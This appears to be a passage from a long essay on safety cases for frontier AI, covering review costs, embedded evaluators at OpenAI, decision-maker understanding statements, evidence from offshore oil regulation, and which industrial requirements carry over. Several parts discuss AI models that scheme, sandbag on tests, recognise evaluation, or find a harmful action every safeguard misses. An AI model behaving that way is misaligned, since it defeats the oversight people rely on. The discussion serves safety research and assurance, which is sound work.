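In practice, a counter-case also differs from Clymer and colleagues' kind of risk case in who bears the burden of proof. If critics have to argue that a system is dangerous, a lack of evidence counts in the developer's favour, which is the problem Greenblatt's opponents raised about risk reports. The reviewers argued only that DeepMind had not justified its claim, so the burden stayed with the company.

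### The cost of a review

One round of the DeepMind review took about four person-months of work, spread over three months. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro about three months after Gemini 3 Pro, and DeepMind expected its safety case to cover new models for four months. When the review appeared in April 2026, Google had already published results for three later models.

Six full-time reviewers could do the same work much faster, in about three weeks. METR published its reviews of the sabotage report a month after receiving the first draft. A developer could therefore get a review before release without much delay, especially if the reviewers began while it was still training the model.

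The supply of reviewers is a bigger constraint. If a developer writes five safety cases for each major model, and each case goes through three rounds of review at four person-months per round, the reviews take 60 person-months per model. A developer with a new model every three months would need 20 full-time reviewers, and five such developers would need 100. The companies could easily pay for this, but few people have experience in both AI evaluation and safety engineering. Later rounds would probably take less work than the first, and reviewers could reuse much of what they learned about one model when assessing the next.

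Developers could also save reviewers time by giving them more to work with. In an appendix, the reviewers of DeepMind's case set out what they would like to receive:

- a structured argument that identifies the decision it supports, the version of the model, the place of use and the changes that would invalidate the case;
- full details of each test, including the prompts, tools and pass marks, how the developer chose the pass marks, and what it did to detect deliberate underperformance;
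- a log of hazards, with a target for reducing each risk and an estimate of what remains;
- access to the system, or at least sample records of its behaviour, near misses, and evidence that the promised controls were operating.

They accept that a developer may have to keep some of this evidence secret. In that case, the developer should say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and let trusted reviewers see it. They also recommend listing the company as the author of the case instead of individual employees, because people find it uncomfortable to give and receive criticism.

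A developer that met all these requests could end up with the kind of bulk Haddon-Cave complained about. Paper safety persists in older industries. According to an article from the Hazards Forum, a British safety organisation, safety cases for offshore installations are now 400 to 800 pages long, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one. Lord Cullen, who led the rail inquiry, sensibly suggested keeping the safety case short, with references to the details. Reviewers could then ask for the details they need, and managers would have an argument they could read.

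### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

Assessors who work inside a company don't have to wait for a finished document. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match a promise by Anthropic to take in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz collected the details:

- *Apollo Research* will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would notice.
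- *METR* will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run, but had proposed a broader survey.
- *Transluce* will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- *Goodfire* will study what happens inside the models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

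Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from them, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

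These terms protect Apollo's conclusions better than the evidence for them. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored an alert during training, but there was no written record and OpenAI declined to confirm it, the public would learn only that Apollo couldn't publish something. Zvi adds that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk to only some of its staff. That is a serious limitation, since the Nimrod's safety case was prepared without the people who knew the aircraft best.

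None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mikita Balesni, the lead author of the 2024 scheming sketch, had recently left OpenAI and recalled asking colleagues why they were negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised far more. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements are worthwhile but fall well short of what Altman promised. The agreements at least address the timing problem, because the assessors will study how OpenAI trains and tests its models, and much of what they find should apply to the next model.

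### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

Even a good safety case with a hostile review is of little use if the person who signs it off doesn't understand it. In their August 2026 paper, Barrett and colleagues warn that such sign-offs are becoming more likely, because companies are rushing and can use AI to write documents that look coherent. Writing a good safety case used to be evidence that its authors understood the system, but a manager can now produce one without that understanding.

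One proposal is for the decision-maker to produce a "Personal Understanding Statement", a small safety case whose top-level claim is that they understand enough to make the decision. It covers four subjects: the system and its surroundings, the argument for the system's safety, the decision, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. The decision-maker must be able to explain each subject, reason about it, make predictions, challenge it and revise it, which makes 20 things to test. They also record what they don't understand and whether it matters.

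Suppose a manager is about to approve a model based on an inability argument. An examiner could ask whether the argument would still hold if the model had recognised that it was being tested. A manager who had read only the summary would struggle to answer, but one who understood the argument would see at once that the model's low scores might then be weak evidence of inability. Similarly, the officials who signed off the Nimrod safety case could have been asked what would happen if fuel leaked onto a hot pipe.

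Barrett and colleagues tried the method on their fictional robotics firm and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that working out what the decision-maker needed to understand also led them to change the system and the safety argument. They devised tests for all four subjects but have not yet given them to anyone, so nobody knows whether a manager who passed would make better decisions than one who failed.

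## Whether established industries are the right standard

Most criticisms of the AI sketches compare them with practice in industries that have used safety cases for decades. The comparison is fair only if that practice works and AI developers can adopt it. There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, even in those industries.

### The York argument

Feakins and colleagues set out the reasoning they find in the 2024 papers by Clymer, Buhl and their co-authors:

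1. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
2. Those industries have useful techniques that can transfer to frontier AI.
3. Developers should therefore use safety cases for frontier AI.

They add a condition. If developers adopt none of the relevant techniques, the second statement becomes irrelevant and the justification fails.

Taken literally, the condition doesn't apply, because Feakins and colleagues say that every article they surveyed draws on safety-critical methods or literature in some form. They object that the sketches adopt too little of it. This undermines the justification only if the omitted techniques, such as thorough hazard analysis, are the ones that make safety cases worthwhile. That is plausible, but nobody has established which parts of a safety case do the most good.

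The first statement is also too weak for the argument, because an industry can use a method for decades without benefiting from it. Feakins and colleagues write elsewhere that both 2024 papers rely on industries having used safety cases "successfully", which is harder to show than use alone.

Even if few techniques transfer, some reasons to use safety cases would remain. Buhl and colleagues argue that writing out an argument exposes gaps in it. They also think safety cases suit an industry as new as AI, where experts can't yet say which precautions work, because developers can choose their methods instead of following rules that may soon be out of date. But this also gives reviewers more discretion, and a regulator under political pressure could accept a poor argument more easily than it could ignore a broken rule.

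### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for safety cases, citing *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021). These three engineers call the evidence "weak". The main study they found, by Rinehart and two colleagues in 2017, relied on interviews and a review of literature that contained very little systematic empirical work. The three engineers describe reports of successful large projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes". Habli later co-wrote the York critique of the AI sketches.

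They also point out that money spent on a safety case can't be spent on other safety work. Even if safety cases do some good, strict design standards might do more for the same cost.

One reason for the lack of evidence is that major accidents are rare. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) attributes this explanation to earlier work by Sujan and Habli, who add that industries prepare safety cases in very different ways. Suppose an industry averages one major accident every 20 years, and safety cases halve that rate. The chance of 20 years without an accident then rises from about 37% to 61%, so a clean record over that period would be only weak evidence that safety cases work.

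Some of the best available evidence comes from offshore oil and gas. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry led to regulations in 1992 that required a safety case for every installation in British waters. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, an official evaluation in 1995 estimated that the regime had reduced the average risk to an individual by about 70%.

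That evaluation, HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), took its risk figures from a limited number of safety cases, the same documents whose value is in question. The 70% is therefore a reduction in the risk that operators calculated, not in the number of accidents.

The effect of safety cases is also hard to separate from that of other changes. Oil & Gas Journal reports that carrying out all of Cullen's recommendations cost the industry £2.3–2.6 billion, with about 80% spent on better hardware. In a survey for HSE, nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other 12 gave the main credit to Cullen's report. Managers generally thought better safety management would reduce accidents in the long term, but that its effect couldn't be separated from other causes.

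A later study by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, used data on actual leaks of oil and gas, which can cause fires and explosions. It found a statistically significant fall in leaks between 1995 and 2011, after allowing for the age, type and location of installations, among other factors. But the data begin after the regulations came into force, so the study can't compare leaks before and after. Better technology might have produced a similar fall without safety cases.

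These studies give some reason to think that the offshore regime as a whole made platforms safer. They provide much less evidence about the value of the documents alone, because the regime also included a regulator that could refuse a safety case. From the end of November 1995, it was illegal to operate an installation without a safety case that HSE had accepted. An AI company that writes a safety case with no such regulator can't assume it will get the same benefit.

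Established industries also often fall short of their own standards. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias, assurance after the fact and safety cases as a paperwork exercise among the weaknesses of current practice. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues) mentions similar complaints about a "tick-box" approach. The York critics fault the AI sketches for starting with a finished model, but some established industries evidently do much the same. The critics are comparing the sketches with good practice, which may be quite different from typical practice.

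Studies could provide better evidence of whether safety cases work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins outline a study of aircraft software that would compare safety cases with two other methods, first by how well engineers understood the hazards and then by safety incidents over five years. They expect it to be expensive, but AI researchers could run a much cheaper experiment. They could give two groups of reviewers the same test results, one as a structured argument and the other as an ordinary report, with several deliberate mistakes in each. If the first group didn't find more of the mistakes, that would cast doubt on the claim that structured arguments expose gaps.

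### How frontier AI differs

Bloomfield and Rushby find the traditional process hard to apply to general-purpose models because developers typically don't know where people will use a model, what other components will surround it, or how it works in any detail.

*No specification or fixed setting.* US nuclear regulators can focus on accidents that damage a reactor's core, and drug regulators can choose in advance which health effects to measure. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, contrasts this with AI, whose possible harms range from cyberattacks to job losses. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every way a widely available model could cause harm, and suggest that developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications instead.

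This difference is partly the developer's choice. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that companies may now use a general-purpose model for a narrow job instead of building custom software. A hospital that uses one only to summarise letters can specify what a good summary must contain and work out what happens if the model omits an allergy. A company that chooses to let anyone use the same model for anything can't do this.

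*Poor understanding of the model.* When engineers have to use a component they can't fully trust, they add a "guard", a simpler and more dependable component that checks it. For example, a nuclear plant's protection system can keep pressure and temperature within safe limits without measuring everything that happens in the core. Similarly, ordinary access controls could stop an AI agent from changing live services, whatever its reasons. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of such methods in the company and national frameworks they examined. The frameworks relied on adjusting the AI model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse". The sketches that rely on control measures are closer to the engineers' approach.

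There is little failure data for frontier AI, whereas aviation regulators could derive their limits from many flights by broadly similar aircraft. Karnofsky wrote in December 2024 that there were no case studies or useful statistics on AI-assisted attacks with chemical or biological weapons, and no existing systems that clearly posed the risk. AI agents have since caused real incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. But a few incidents involving different models and settings don't give a reliable accident rate, and the next model may behave differently.

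Some alignment researchers consider safety engineering the wrong model for AI because an AI system may act against its assessors. In their view, an aircraft is dangerous because it has a huge number of interacting parts, though engineers can understand and test each one. An AI system may have only a few components, but one of them is a black box that might be trying to defeat the safeguards. They think a closer comparison is protecting a company from disloyal employees.

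An adversary makes some standard calculations unreliable. A scheming model that found one harmful action every safeguard misses could take it every time. The failure rate would then depend on the model's choices, and past tests might not predict it.

Other researchers reply that we can't rule out such behaviour because we currently lack the skill, a gap that alignment research is supposed to close, and that comparing AI with aircraft is useful because it shows how large the gap is. This is a good reason to aim for aviation's level of confidence, but it doesn't show that aviation's methods are the way to reach it.

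The York critics don't fully address this difference. They object to the term "national security safety case" partly because safety and security have historically been separate fields. But one of the two hazards in their case study is a model that only appears to share its developers' goals. This is a safety problem under Bloomfield and Rushby's definitions, because the system harms the world around it. Assessors would still need to think like security specialists to catch it.

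### Judging early work by how it improves

Karnofsky offers a different standard. He argues that AI companies should develop risk management the way they develop products, by releasing an early version and improving it repeatedly, since waiting for mature methods could take decades. He suggests that critics focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their work and whether they list important open questions and eventually resolve them.

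He was writing about companies' commitments to add safeguards when a model reaches certain capabilities, not about safety case sketches. His test needs a small change for a safety case about one model, because the model may be obsolete before anyone revises the document. Later work on the same argument, by anyone, therefore matters more than revisions to the document. The table lists the main examples up to late 2026.

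| Publication | What followed | Open questions resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Framework by Clymer and colleagues | AISI researchers built the cyber template and a control sketch on it | Some questions about how to structure an argument |
| Cyber template | Barrett and colleagues added part of the missing argument about novel attacks | Few: the added argument uses invented confidence figures |
| Anthropic's sketches | Anthropic wrote risk reports on real models, and METR reviewed some of them | Few of those about looking inside models |
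| DeepMind's case | DeepMind tested later models, and outside reviewers wrote three counter-cases | None evident when the review appeared in April 2026 |
| Debate sketch | Researchers published a new protocol, corrected its proof and ran experiments | Two missing premises gained partial support |

The table may omit some follow-up work, and companies may have revised documents privately. Still, all five publications led to further work, so the field does reasonably well on the first half of Karnofsky's test. It does worse on resolving open questions. The most visible progress has been on the debate sketch, probably because Buhl and colleagues described the missing results precisely enough for other researchers to work on them. But the sketch's largest gap, exploration hacking, now looks harder to close.

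DeepMind's case shows why keeping evidence up to date isn't enough. Testing new models kept the evidence current but didn't supply a definition of severe harm or a reason to trust human oversight. Revisions can also weaken a safety case. A company could remove a demanding requirement in each monthly revision, so critics would need to check what changed.

Iteration also works much better when mistakes are easy to notice. If a new product feature fails, users complain within days, but a safety case with a serious flaw may appear to work for years because the catastrophe it is meant to prevent is rare. Outside reviews and attempts to defeat safeguards can provide some of the missing feedback, but they depend on the close criticism of reasoning that Karnofsky wants critics to emphasise less.

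The main disagreement is about what developers may do while their methods are immature. Karnofsky considers it unrealistic to delay AI until risk management can provide high assurance, and hopes that rapid improvement will remove most of the risk. Buhl and colleagues also want developers to start writing safety cases now, but they say decision-makers shouldn't rely on them until the methods are more robust. They add that developers shouldn't deploy sufficiently advanced systems until an adequate safety case is possible.

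Karnofsky's standard is therefore a good way to decide whether a research programme is worth continuing, but a poor way to decide whether to release a dangerous model, because expecting to improve a flawed argument later doesn't protect anyone in the meantime.

### Which requirements carry over

The differences between AI and older industries affect some requirements much more than others.

| Industrial requirement | Does it carry over? | Reason |
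|---|---|---|
| Identify the system, its setting and the decision | Yes | The developer controls or chooses all three |
| Set a limit on risk in advance | Yes | People can decide how much harm to tolerate without understanding the model |
| Name someone who accepts the remaining risk | Yes | This depends on the company, not the technology |
| Explain each step and answer specific doubts | Yes | Reasoning matters more when test results are hard to interpret |
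| Get an independent review | Yes | Unfamiliar systems give authors more chances to make mistakes |
| Keep the case up to date | Yes | Models, users and attackers change quickly |
| Identify all the important hazards | Partly | This is feasible for a narrow use but not for open-ended use |
| Reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable | Partly | Developers can compare safeguards but often can't estimate the harm prevented |
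| Take detailed requirements from industry standards | Not yet | Suitable standards don't exist |
| Verify the software against a full specification | Not for the model | Nobody can fully specify or explain what it has learned |
| Predict failure rates from past performance | Not for a scheming model | It can behave well until it has a reason not to |

The York critics accept some of these limits. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to be hard to apply to frontier AI, and doubt that formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of software, will work on large neural networks. Formal methods could still be useful for the simpler software that restricts what a model can do.

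The case for independent review may be stronger in AI than in established industries. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins describe the McDermid Square, a model from the Ministry of Defence's 2007 safety standard. Under this model, safety cases need more argument, evidence and independence as the problem and the proposed solution become less familiar. A new aircraft with a conventional braking system would need relatively little, whereas a frontier model with an experimental safeguard would need the most. The three engineers present the square as a theory that researchers should test, so it doesn't prove that extra rigour prevents accidents, but it does show that safety engineers don't normally ask for less rigour because a system is new.

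When a method such as aviation's risk calculations doesn't work for AI, the developer still has to deal with the risk the method was meant to control. If a company can't show that an AI agent will almost never sabotage a power grid, it can keep the agent away from the grid, add a safeguard it can verify, or openly ask a regulator to accept a higher risk.
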